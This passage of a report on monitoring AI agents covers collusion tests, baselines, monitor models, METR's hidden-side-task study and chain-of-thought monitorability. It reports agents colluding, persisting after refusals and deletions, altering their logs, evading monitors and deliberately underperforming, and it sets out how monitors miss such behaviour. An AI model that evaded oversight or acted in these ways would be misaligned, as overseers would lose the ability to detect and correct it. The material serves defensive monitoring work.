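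The apparently strong evidence of coordination in Murtuza's first test was an artefact. The test shuffled the agents' names at random to see how often different agents would edit the same page close together by chance. But the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and the result was bound to look extreme. In the corrected test, edits by the same agent were close together more often than chance would predict, which points to ordinary editing sessions.

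The agents were nevertheless coordinating. Murtuza found relay messages and similar language in 4,320 edits (31.6%). The corrected statistic was right about the dominant pattern, but an operator who relied on it alone would have missed the messages. Operators should therefore choose which pairs to compare without using the property they want to test, and should also look at what the runs wrote.

Unrelated runs may also change their behaviour at the same time, for example if five task types all begin to send more data in the same hour. According to the study of electricity demand, shared cooling cycles and demand patterns make otherwise independent loads rise and fall together. The company's tasks may also normally vary together, so it needs a baseline for how closely they do so before it treats such a change as suspicious.

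*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes testing whether one agent is influencing another by comparing the suspected partner with an outsider in the same role. If the partner acts on the wording of a message and the outsider doesn't, the sender and the partner may share a private convention. The company's engineers could give a suspicious note to a fresh run of the same task and see whether it responds in the same way. A fresh run of the same model may also understand the convention, so the outsider should preferably use a different model.

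This method cannot detect agents that coordinate only because their incentives align, since their messages contain nothing unusual. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests looking at outcomes instead, such as prices, bids or resource use that stay suspiciously stable. When the agents belong to different organisations, someone has to collect data on those outcomes from all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations which let their agents interact agree to share monitoring data. In its example, a marketplace detects matching price rises and suspends the agents responsible.

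### Refusals followed by another attempt

An agent's second attempt after a refusal can be informative even in a single run, with no baseline for comparison. The task specification separates permitted routes from forbidden ones, so software can raise an alarm the first time an agent tries a forbidden route, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Repeating the same request by the same route needs no alarm, because that is usually a reasonable response to an outage. In the sales example, the gateway's refusal at 02:14 and the identity service's record of another job's account at 02:16 share a run identifier, so software can connect them without anyone reading the transcript.

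Operators can total the permitted retries for each task type. If a total rises over several days, a credential may have expired or the task may have become impossible.

A rule applied to each run separately can miss persistence spread over many runs. On the wiki, a volunteer moderator deleted the agents' pages by hand. Murtuza traced 62 edits that re-created deleted material to the deletions they followed, and found that they were made under 53 different agent names. With barely more than one re-creation per name, a rule triggered only when the same agent did it twice would have missed most of them. Operators should also count attempts per object across all runs.

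Averages would have hidden this behaviour. Pages had about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, so deletion generally reduced activity even though some agents persisted.

Murtuza's program initially found no re-creations. One file listed each page with a prefix and another listed it without, so the program could not match any of the 5,217 deletions to a page's history. Correcting this allowed it to match 3,969 of them. The program had also searched for a type of event that the data did not contain. If the company's new rule reports no retries on its first day, the engineers should test the rule on a run with a known refusal before they trust the result.

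### Four kinds of behaviour that monitoring tends to miss

Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour. Statistical methods help with some of them much more than with others.

| Arora's kind of behaviour | What can help | How it can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | Cumulative sums of retries, privileges and compute | The increase stays below the allowance |
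| Coordination visible only at group level | The graph of runs and shared objects | The agents use a busy service, or one that belongs to another company |
| An agent editing its own activity logs | Counts of missing or conflicting entries, compared with the usual number | The agent falsifies an action that no other system records |
| An authorised tool used for an unintended purpose | Comparison of the order and content of tool calls with other runs of the task | The number, order and cost of the calls are all normal |

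Misuse of an authorised tool is especially hard to detect from measurements. For example, an agent that has to send a weekly summary to a supplier could include a confidential price list in it. The message would be of ordinary length and go to an approved address, so only its text would reveal the problem. The TechRadar article makes the related point that a sequence of actions can be harmful even when each action is legitimate.

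### Baselines that contain the problem

Every comparison with a baseline assumes that the baseline runs contained no unreported optimisation. If the company's agents were already using 3 extra units when the engineers collected their figures, the baseline would be 103 and none of the tests above would detect the extra use. Stable figures can also hide a change. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. An operator who tracked only the overall rate would have thought the run was normal, and one who set a baseline halfway through would have accepted some of the serious cases as normal.

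A baseline that updates itself can hide slow change. Suppose the company uses the average of the previous 20 days, and unassigned work grows by 0.1 units a day. The baseline lags the current level by about 1 unit, which is less than the allowance of 1.5, so the excess never builds up in the cumulative-sum test. After a year, each run uses about 36 extra units. To prevent this, the engineers should keep a fixed, dated baseline alongside the moving one and review any large difference between the two.

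Operators can also collect some of the baseline runs in an environment with no outside network or shared storage, where many side tasks are impossible. An agent may behave differently there, but a large gap between the closed environment and normal operation would be worth explaining. Operators can also use the task's inputs, such as the number of records to load, to estimate what it should need without relying on past runs.

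The choice of baseline can also produce false alarms. In a simulation, *Recursive Governance* (2026) separated ten healthy agents from seven with artificially shifted behaviour, without error. When the baseline was set by a different method, three of the healthy agents crossed the warning level. The simulation shows how much the baseline matters, but its perfect separation of artificial drift is weak evidence about real agents.

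### What changes when the model changes

An update to the model can immediately invalidate a baseline. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a monitor on agents running one model and applied it to agents running another, with the same task and tools. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recalibrating the monitor on the second model raised its AUROC to 0.885.

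Changes to the task can have similar effects. Smékal found that reducing a full task description to a short account of what the user needed raised costs by about 30% on average and 115% on one task. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) found that *LumiMAS*, a monitoring system for groups of agents, needed retraining when a tool was replaced, but usually not when a task was reworded with a similar meaning. The company should start a new baseline after any change of model or tool, and test a reworded task before reusing the old baseline.

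Engineers can start by running the old and new models side by side on the same tasks. With 200 runs of each and a standard deviation of 20 units, the standard error of the difference is 2 units. If the new model does 3 units of unassigned work per run, the engineers will probably not notice, and will then include that work in the new baseline. They would need about 800 runs of each model for the difference to reach three standard errors. Even then, the difference may only mean that the new model reasons at greater length.

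### Error rates in published studies

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested detectors on systems in which several agents work together. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) recorded runs of a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and reduced each run to 16 features, including token counts, duration and the path through agents and tools. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had agents solve escape-room puzzles whose correct steps were known in advance, so software could label every mistake. Solomon and colleagues trained their detector on more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application, then tested it on deliberate attacks and on natural failures such as invented facts.

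| Study | Test data | Training of the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Stock-market assistant, from 4,275 runs in all | Labelled good and bad runs | Precision 99.8%, recall 97.0% |
| Pathak and colleagues | The same | Good runs only | Precision 97.9%, recall 96.4% |
| Pathak and colleagues | The same | No labels | Precision 83.3%, recall 95.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 17,180 actions in all, about 20% of them faulty | Labelled good and bad actions | Best AUROC 0.88 |
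| Ma and colleagues | The same | Good actions only | Best AUROC 0.70 |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | No labels | AUROC 0.54 to 0.60 for the language models, which did best |
| Solomon and colleagues | 200 runs per test, half of them bad | Good runs only | Recall 76.8%, false positive rate 26.7% |

The results from Pathak and colleagues look far better than the others, partly because of how they labelled their data. They counted a run as anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once. The number of tool calls was among the features that most influenced the detectors, so the detectors could learn part of the labelling rule. Many of the company's tasks have to use the same tool repeatedly, so this rule would label normal runs of those tasks as anomalous.

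About 62% of the labelled stock-market runs were also anomalous, which makes high precision much easier to achieve. The published figures for the detector trained only on good runs imply about nine false alarms among 271 normal runs, or 3.3%. If 10 of the company's 2,000 daily runs were bad, the same rate would produce about 66 false alarms a day, and precision would fall from 98% to about 13%. The average false positive rate that Solomon and colleagues report would produce about 530 false alarms a day. Their second stage, in which a language model classifies each alert, removed roughly 60% of false positives, which would still leave more than 200 a day.

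Nearly all the anomalies in these studies were mistakes or deliberate attacks, so the error rates apply only indirectly to unreported optimisation, but the missed cases are still informative. In the stock-market tests by Pathak and colleagues, the best detector trained on labelled runs missed 13 bad runs, and the best one trained only on good runs missed the same 13 and three more. The missed runs were generally short and took a slightly wrong path without errors or loops, so their measurements stayed within normal ranges. In the escape rooms, detectors were close to guessing (0.51 on average) when an agent chose the wrong puzzle to attempt next, because recognising that mistake requires understanding the whole plan. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve, so checking only the final answer would have missed them.

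Exact checks did better than statistical detection in one direct comparison. Dubey's program recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with a false positive rate of 17%. Dubey had deliberately introduced most of these failures, and few real tasks end in a total that a program can recompute. Where such a check exists, the company should use it before any statistical test.

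Statistical detectors have particular trouble with omissions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. Language models that read the text may do better, but the paper cites a test of five models and five prompting methods in which none scored above 0.65 at recognising false claims of success.

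## Reading transcripts with monitor models

A monitor model is a language model that reads a run's transcript, looks for activity outside the task and scores how suspicious the run looks. It can check for problems that are visible only in the text of a message, such as an agent including a confidential price list in its weekly summary to a supplier. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that such monitors rarely get clear instructions about what to look for.

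### Inputs, instructions, score and threshold

For the imaginary company's nightly dependency update, the monitor needs the task specification, the transcript and the final report. It uses the specification to judge whether an edit to a particular file is part of the job, and the report to check whether the agent disclosed any odd actions in the transcript. The tool gateway's record of the agent's actions is also useful, because the agent could not have written it.

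The agent produces much of what the monitor reads. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends that operators who treat an agent as a potential adversary also treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. A transcript may describe an action misleadingly or contain text that the monitor mistakes for an instruction. Operators should therefore give the monitor no tools and let it return only a score and an explanation.

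METR has published an abbreviated version of the instructions it gave monitors in a study described below. The monitor has to judge whether the agent pursued a different task from the one assigned, either instead of it or in addition to it. The instructions list examples such as backdoors (hidden ways into a program) and materials unrelated to the task. The monitor should ignore anything the task would normally require, even hacking, and should not flag an agent that only refuses to work. The instructions appear twice, before and after the transcript.

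The company could ask the monitor narrower questions. The monitor would first list every action that the specification does not cover, then those that the report leaves out, and only then give a score. It could also score different kinds of behaviour separately, because the company's engineers would handle an exaggerated report very differently from a disabled check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguishes overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task done, from weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases of overselling in 1.8% of the coding sessions it examined and severe cases of weakened monitoring or review in 1.9%. At those rates, the company would have 36 and 38 such runs a day, respectively.

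A score is more useful than a yes or no because the operator can choose the threshold for an alert. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that whole-number scores from 1 to 10 worked significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when few false alarms were acceptable. Sometimes the monitor returns no valid score because it refuses or the transcript is too long. Storf and colleagues recorded a 5 when they could not extract a score, while METR recorded a 0 for transcripts that were too long. In daily use, a run given a 0 for this reason would be cleared without any monitor having read it, so the company should put such runs in a separate queue.

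Engineers set the threshold by scoring a sample of innocent runs and finding the value that only a chosen share of them exceeds. A false positive rate of 5% would mean about 100 flagged runs a day at the company, and 1% about 20. Thresholds for lower rates take more innocent runs to set reliably. With 120 innocent runs, a 5% threshold depends on the six highest scores, but a 1% threshold depends on roughly one. The engineers would need about 600 innocent runs to have six above a 1% threshold. They would also have to repeat the process whenever the agent's model or the monitor's model changed.

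### Checking before, during or after a run

A monitor can check each action before the agent executes it, read the transcript at intervals during the run, or read the whole transcript afterwards. Suppose a run has 59 actions, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, and the monitor rereads everything so far at every check. Checking all n actions, at k tokens each, then requires it to read

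k × n(n + 1) / 2 = 1,000 × 59 × 60 / 2 = 1.77 million tokens,

which is 30 times as much as a single reading at the end. Many AI suppliers charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, so the difference in cost would be smaller. The table also assumes that each check takes three seconds.

| When the monitor checks | Delay to the agent | Tokens read per run | What it can see | What it can prevent |
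|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | About 3 minutes in total | 1.77 million | The proposed action and everything before it, but no result | The action itself |
| Every ten actions | None, if the agent continues during the check | 209,000 | Sequences of actions and their results | Later actions in the run |
| After the run | None | 59,000 | The whole run and the final report | Use of the results, and similar runs later |

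Redwood Research recommends using checks before execution selectively to limit these drawbacks, and considers them especially important where an agent's permissions might let it do damage during the run. OpenAI's auto-review works this way, and at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot it would check about four of the 59 actions. Auto-review does not cover work inside the sandbox, so operators should combine it with one of the other two checks.

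Checks during a run are useful only if a person or software can act on them quickly. Rein cites an incident report in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through an internet service that it should not have used for that purpose. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A response that slow would come too late for the company's dependency update, which has to end within 90 minutes. Software could pause a run as soon as the monitor flags it, but this would also interrupt innocent runs.

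A monitor can confirm that the agent left something out of its final report only after the run ends, when the report exists. Operators who want to find unreported optimisation therefore need to have transcripts read afterwards, even if they also run earlier checks. For the nightly update, the company could check the few actions that cross the sandbox boundary before they happen, and read every completed transcript before an engineer accepts the pull request. A longer task with access to customer data would justify checks during the run as well.

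### How a check on each action can fail

METR has described a basic monitor that reviews each action before execution. If the monitor flags an action as potentially harmful, it pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a person. According to The Indian Express, METR identified four ways this arrangement can fail. The examples and responses below apply these failures to the company.

| Failure | Example at the company | Possible response |
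|---|---|---|
| The action falls outside the monitor's criteria | The monitor looks for data leaks, and an agent uses processor time on an unassigned job | Ask about every action outside the task specification |
| The monitor never receives the action | A subagent's tool calls go into a transcript that nobody sends to the monitor | Count the actions the monitor read and compare the number with the gateway's record |
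| The action evades detection | The monitor reads the action but accepts a misleading explanation for it | Compare the explanation with independent records, or use a second monitor |
| A human reviewer wrongly clears the action | A tired engineer approves the twentieth alert of the night | Require a written reason and have a colleague check a sample |

A better monitor model would help with evasion and might compensate for badly written criteria, but it would not help with actions it never receives or with a reviewer's mistake, such as the advice to let OpenAI's test continue after the port sweep in June.

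### Splitting long transcripts and reading related runs together

Coding agents often produce transcripts of more than 500,000 tokens, but tests of monitors have rarely included any above 100,000. Monitor models become less reliable on long inputs. When researchers placed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity in front of transcripts containing dangerous actions, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed those actions between 2 and 30 times as often as without it. Repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals through the transcript reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Recall measured on short test runs could therefore greatly overstate the share of dangerous actions a monitor would catch when an agent works all night.

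Operators can split a long transcript into parts and have the monitor read each part separately, but the monitor may then miss connections between parts. For example, an agent might find a password in the second part and use it in the seventh, where the login would look ordinary. To reduce this risk, operators can overlap neighbouring parts, include the task specification with each one, and add a list of the credentials, files and addresses the agent has already used. Software should compile the list from the gateway's record, because a summary written by a model might omit the important item.

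Splitting also raises the number of false alarms. If a run has ten parts and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent parts, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If all 2,000 runs were that long, the company would have about 190 false alarms a day instead of 20. Engineers can avoid this by taking the highest score in each run and setting the threshold on those scores.

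Another design uses two models in sequence. The first reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious passages. The second receives only those passages and a description of the task, and gives the score. The second model has much less to read, but it can't recover a passage that the first one overlooked.

Some behaviour only becomes clear when a monitor compares several runs. Wijk and colleagues selected 30 agents at random from the July message board and traced the assignments they had received from one another. Nine of the 30 had at some point worked on something that originated with the same coordinating agent, often after other agents had passed it on. Someone who read one of these transcripts would see an agent accept a request, but would need to read several to see how many requests had the same source.

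The graph of runs and shared objects can help the company choose which runs to read together. In the earlier example, 12 runs from different tasks left unlisted files in one folder. Together, their complete transcripts would be about 700,000 tokens long, enough to cause the problem described above. The monitor could instead receive the 12 task specifications, the files and the roughly 20 actions around each visit to the folder. It might find that one run's file contains an answer that another run later used, or that all 12 files are logs from the same faulty library.

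The monitor could look for hidden preferences by reading the explanations from 40 runs in which agents chose between equally good libraries. If the agents praise one library for its small size and ignore that its competitors are just as small, the stated reason is doubtful. A large group of runs contains more coincidences, so the engineers should select the runs by a rule they chose beforehand.

### METR's test with hidden side tasks

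In January 2026 METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a test of whether agents can complete a side task without alerting a monitor that expects them to be doing something else. The six main tasks included finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election. METR writes that the main tasks take people 2 minutes to 4 hours, but its task list has the longest at 8 hours. The nine side tasks would take a person from about ten seconds to two hours. They included counting the odd numbers in a short list, installing a package with a known security flaw and solving a mathematical puzzle.

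METR showed the monitor the main task and the transcript but not the instruction to do the side task. The monitor gave each run a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent-monitor pair, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had only a main task. An agent succeeded if it completed the side task and its run scored below the threshold.

METR found that more capable monitors caught more side tasks and that more capable agents evaded detection more often. It measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's chance of completing it falls to about half. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, agents tended to evade detection more often as their time horizon grew relative to the monitor's. An operator who saves money by using a much weaker model to monitor a strong agent should therefore expect to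 catch a smaller share of side tasks.

Access to reasoning helped monitors considerably with one agent, GPT-5. Among runs in which it completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 52% without its reasoning and 80% with it, a gain of 28 percentage points. METR's post originally reported an increase from 39% to 92%, and METR changed this in late January to an increase from 30% to 88%. An erratum of 23 July 2026 corrected the rates to the current ones, but the post's summary still gives the gain as over 50 points, apparently because METR did not update it.

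For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corrected rates are 72% when monitors can't see its reasoning and 78% when they can. METR suggests that the gain may be smaller than for GPT-5 because it had only summaries of Claude's reasoning but the full text of GPT-5's, or because monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions. The rates for the two agents are not directly comparable, because METR excluded failed side tasks and transcripts that the monitors couldn't process, which left a different mix of runs for each agent.

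These figures are averages across monitors of very different ability. As a monitor, GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run on the clearer and longer side tasks, so an operator with a strong monitor might do better than 52% on tasks of that kind.

Most monitors were good at describing the events in a transcript, but they fairly often identified an unrelated action without rating it suspicious enough to flag. For example, one agent was assigned to get a secret from a small language model by sending it messages, and it downloaded and ran a program that searches a computer for security weaknesses. GPT-4o identified this action but treated it as a possible part of the assigned task. In another run, an agent repeatedly returned to the same odd phrase in its notes. GPT-5 gave the run a probability of 0.03, well below the flagging threshold of 0.12, although METR thought a person would probably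 have found the behaviour suspicious.

The monitor's list of unusual actions can be more useful than its score. If the company asks for the list separately, ordinary software can compare each item with the task specification, and a lenient judgement by the monitor no longer decides the outcome. The list will include many harmless extra actions, so the engineers may have to add common ones to the specification.

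The study may overstate or understate how well monitors can detect side tasks. METR had not trained or specially prompted the agents to hide side tasks, and only a small minority of runs involved any interesting attempt to do so. Many agents discussed the side task openly in their output. Agents that tried harder to hide it might escape detection more often. But METR says the monitors could also be better prompted. Some transcripts were too long for the weaker monitors, and METR counted these as a probability of zero. This lowered recall, especially for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't process 23% of its runs.

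The thresholds were also noisy. Each depended on a handful of innocent runs, and in the worst cases the 95% confidence interval for an agent's success rate was about 50 percentage points wide. With so few tasks, METR found no convincing relationship between how long a task was and how hard it was to monitor. Some of the side tasks were hardly a fair test of a monitor. For example, an agent can count odd numbers in its reasoning and write down a single digit, so a monitor that can't see the reasoning has almost nothing to detect.

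### Tuning a monitor on synthetic transcripts

Operators rarely have enough real cases of misbehaviour to choose between sets of monitor instructions. Storf and colleagues tested whether invented cases could be used instead. They defined scheming, in summary, as an AI model deceiving humans about its actions and intentions while pursuing misaligned goals. They had language models generate 2,000 transcripts, half with scheming and half without. One method produced a whole transcript at once, then revised it to look more realistic. The other had one model act as the agent while a second simulated the results of its tool calls.

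Storf and colleagues ran the final test on 7,500 transcripts that they had not used in tuning. The transcripts came from agents running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in real software environments. In half of them, the agent had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task as well. Programs checked whether each side task had succeeded, so the labels did not depend on another model's output. The researchers removed the agents' reasoning from every transcript.

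They measured a monitor's recall R at every false positive rate f from 0 to 20% and took the average:

score = (1 / 0.2) × ∫₀^0.2 R(f) df.

A perfect monitor scores 1, while one that guesses has R(f) = f and scores 0.1. Storf and colleagues tried 15 sets of instructions with each of three monitor models and chose the combination that did best on the synthetic data. On the real environments, the chosen monitors scored 0.853 or 0.866, depending on which of the two kinds of synthetic data was used to choose them. The synthetic cases were evidently similar enough to the test cases to identify good instructions.

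Further work on the instructions mostly failed to help. Storf and colleagues rewrote them both by hand, after studying the monitor's errors, and with automated software. One round of human editing significantly improved the results on the test transcripts. The other rewrites did not, and some made the results worse. In these cases the monitor was overfitting, because the new instructions relied on quirks of the synthetic data that were absent from the real environments. In a smaller trial with the open model Kimi K2.6, choosing among the 15 sets of instructions raised the model's score by 0.19, but neither rewriting them nor retraining the model produced a further significant gain.

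Unrealistic training data may not be the whole explanation. When Storf and colleagues tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts from the real environments, it scored 0.81, no better than the monitors they had tuned on synthetic ones. They suspect that a monitor can learn only so much from actions alone, though they tried only a modest amount of tuning in this experiment.

The paper recommends that operators collect varied monitor instructions from several models and human experts, test them on synthetic transcripts, choose the best and stop there. The company could do this in a few days, but it should not expect the published scores to carry over. A false positive rate of 20% would mean about 400 false alarms a day, and a monitor with a good average score can still have low recall at a 1% false positive rate.

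The test cases were also extreme. Storf and colleagues designed the side tasks to be clearly serious and excluded every run in which the agent attempted one and failed. This removed about 49% of the runs with a side task. Failed attempts were among the earliest signals in several of the incidents described above, so the study did not test whether monitors can detect them, which is an important part of an operator's work.

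The monitors' explanations give some idea of what they can detect. When monitors succeeded, they often cited needlessly complicated code, actions that differed from what the agent told the user, special treatment of particular inputs, and comments in which the agent revealed what it was doing. They often failed when an agent disclosed an action but described it as harmless, gave a plausible technical reason for it, or presented it as extra help. A monitor that compares the effects of an agent's actions with the task specification relies less on the agent's description of them.

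### Why chain of thought helps

Two agents can perform the same action for different reasons. An agent that copies a table to a temporary folder, for example, may be making a sensible backup or starting a side task, and its chain of thought may show which. The chain of thought can also reveal a plan before the agent acts, which gives a monitor more time to respond.

Long or difficult work is especially likely to leave such evidence, because a model that can't solve a problem in one step has to write down intermediate results. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were keen to alter the record of their actions but did not seem interested in manipulating their chain of thought. One agent questioned whether its thoughts were logged. If the agents were open partly because they didn't expect anyone to read their reasoning, future models may be less open.

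Storf and colleagues left reasoning out of their test because they expect it to become less reliable. They cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer and that training can make the text illegible. They also note that future models may reason without producing any text. An operator can see how much its monitoring depends on the reasoning by comparing a monitor's results with and without it, as METR did.

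### When chain of thought may stop helping

Some AI suppliers give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The model that writes the summary keeps what seems important and may leave out a brief remark about an unassigned goal. Operators who rely on summaries should also test their monitors on summaries, because tests on the full text may overstate how well the monitors work.

Training can also remove incriminating thoughts from a model's written reasoning. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the content of the reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable thoughts without changing its actions. OpenAI has shown that this can happen and has a policy against grading the chain of thought during training. It later discovered that it had accidentally graded it in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini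 models. GPT-5.5 was not among them. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Operators can't inspect their suppliers' training runs, so they depend on disclosures like this one.

Short side tasks are a problem even without such pressure. An agent may not need written reasoning to pick one publisher's library over another or add one line to a file. The chain of thought is likely to be most informative about complex projects and least informative about small, repeated choices, which could add up across the company's 2,000 runs.

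OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, it deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which is consistent with the problem with short side tasks.

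OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. An operator whose agents have no such instructions should expect less evasion. But monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard tests, according to system-card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. A monitor that worked well with Sol may therefore miss more when an operator switches to Astra, even if Astra isn't trying to hide anything.

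OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. This suggests that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support that conclusion. But if the monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of the decrease could reflect misbehaviour they no longer detected. A fall in flags is stronger evidence of better behaviour if flags from monitors that read only actions fall by a similar amount.

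Changes to how models compute could make them even harder to monitor. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) found that several AI safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because they feared other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

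OpenAI monitors Astra's full transcripts, including the reasoning, but says its findings underline the need for methods beyond the chain of thought. One such method is a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The company should also run some monitoring on actions alone and test it with seeded cases, so that it learns early if the reasoning has stopped helping the monitor.

### Using a model to monitor its own kind

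The company could monitor its agents with the model that runs them, a related model from the same supplier, or a model from another supplier. A related model may share the agent's blind spots. If training has taught both models that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the monitor may describe the shortcut accurately and still give it a low score. A more speculative concern is that a related model might deliberately protect the agent. The July agents' inclination to help their peers does not establish that a related model would favour them when judging their transcripts.

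However, METR found that monitoring works better when the monitor is capable relative to the agent, so the operator of a leading model may have few suitable monitors to choose from, and some will probably come from the same supplier. Wijk and colleagues accepted this kind of risk when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Some of the difficulties seemed ordinary. For example, their automated classifier was especially bad at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

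METR's study can't settle the dispute because, at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 transcripts that came from a service with visible reasoning. Those runs don't show whether an equally capable model from another company would have caught more. A supplier may not let competitors' models read its full reasoning text, as OpenAI's request illustrates.

Storf and colleagues found that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google performed about equally well as monitors when given a variety of basic instructions and transcripts without any reasoning. An operator would probably lose little recall by using another supplier's model for this kind of check, but would have to send that supplier its transcripts, including any customer data in them.

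Two monitors help most when they make different mistakes. If each has a recall of 80% and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

of bad runs. If they miss exactly the same runs, the second adds nothing. Their false alarms also combine, so two monitors with a false positive rate of 1% each could flag up to 2% of innocent runs. The company can measure the overlap by giving both monitors the same set of known bad transcripts and counting the cases that both miss.

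For the nightly updates, the company could have a model from the agents' own supplier read every transcript, including the reasoning, and a model from a second supplier read only the actions in a random sample of transcripts. Engineers would examine the runs on which the two monitors disagree. If the second monitor repeatedly flags side tasks that the first detected but scored as acceptable, the company should stop relying on the first monitor's scores for that kind of task.

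## Looking for objectives inside the model

When an agent repeatedly makes small choices that its task specification permits, a monitor may find nothing suspicious in any single transcript. Operators can still look for a pattern in the choices, and some can also examine the model itself by reading its internal activity or getting it to disclose what it did.

### Inferring a preference from choices

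Suppose one of the imaginary company's tasks is to rent computing time for overnight jobs from the cheaper of two suppliers, Alder and Birch. In 1,000 cases the prices were equal, so the stated criterion gave no reason to prefer either supplier, and the agent chose Alder 580 times. Without a preference it would choose Alder about 500 times, with a standard error of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8.

If the choices are independent, the excess of 80 is about 5 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries. If the 1,000 cases were instead 100 situations that each came up ten times, and the agent always repeated its first choice, the excess would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

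The count suggests an unstated criterion but doesn't identify it. Alder's offers come first in the list and have longer descriptions, and Alder keeps a job's files after the job ends, while Birch deletes them. Engineers can replay the cases and change one of these factors at a time. The results might look like this:

| Change to the 1,000 cases | Times the agent chose Alder's original offer | Likely reading |
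|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | Some preference exists |
| Swap the order of the offers | 574 | Position matters little |
| Swap the suppliers' names | 586 | The name matters little |
| Make the descriptions equally long | 571 | Length matters little |
| Have both suppliers keep the files | 506 | Stored files explain most of the preference |

The difference between two of these counts has a standard error of about 22. The fall from 580 to 506 is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, while the other changes are within the noise. A factor responsible for a quarter of the preference would move the count by only 20, and the engineers would need about 11,000 cases in each condition to detect that at three standard errors. They should also change some factors in pairs, because if either of two features were enough to produce the preference, removing just one would have no effect.

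The engineers now know which feature the agent favours, but several objectives could explain the preference. The agent might be protecting its work against crashes, which would be sensible, or it might be saving downloads or leaving notes for later runs. It might also have no further purpose, and have picked up the habit from training examples in which engineers chose lasting storage.

More experiments can narrow this down. If the preference remains for jobs of a few seconds, where a crash would lose almost no work, protection against crashes is a poor explanation. If it disappears when only engineers can read the stored files, the agent probably favours storage that later runs can use. It could be keeping either downloads or notes for those runs, so the engineers would have to open the files to find out. Experiments like these can exclude some of the explanations an operator would worry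 about, though Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that no set of choices can exclude every alternative.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of a model's behaviour. It measures a tool's value by how much better an agent predicts that behaviour with the tool than without it. The company could apply the same standard to its engineers' explanations by testing whether they correctly predict the model's choices in cases the engineers have not yet tried.

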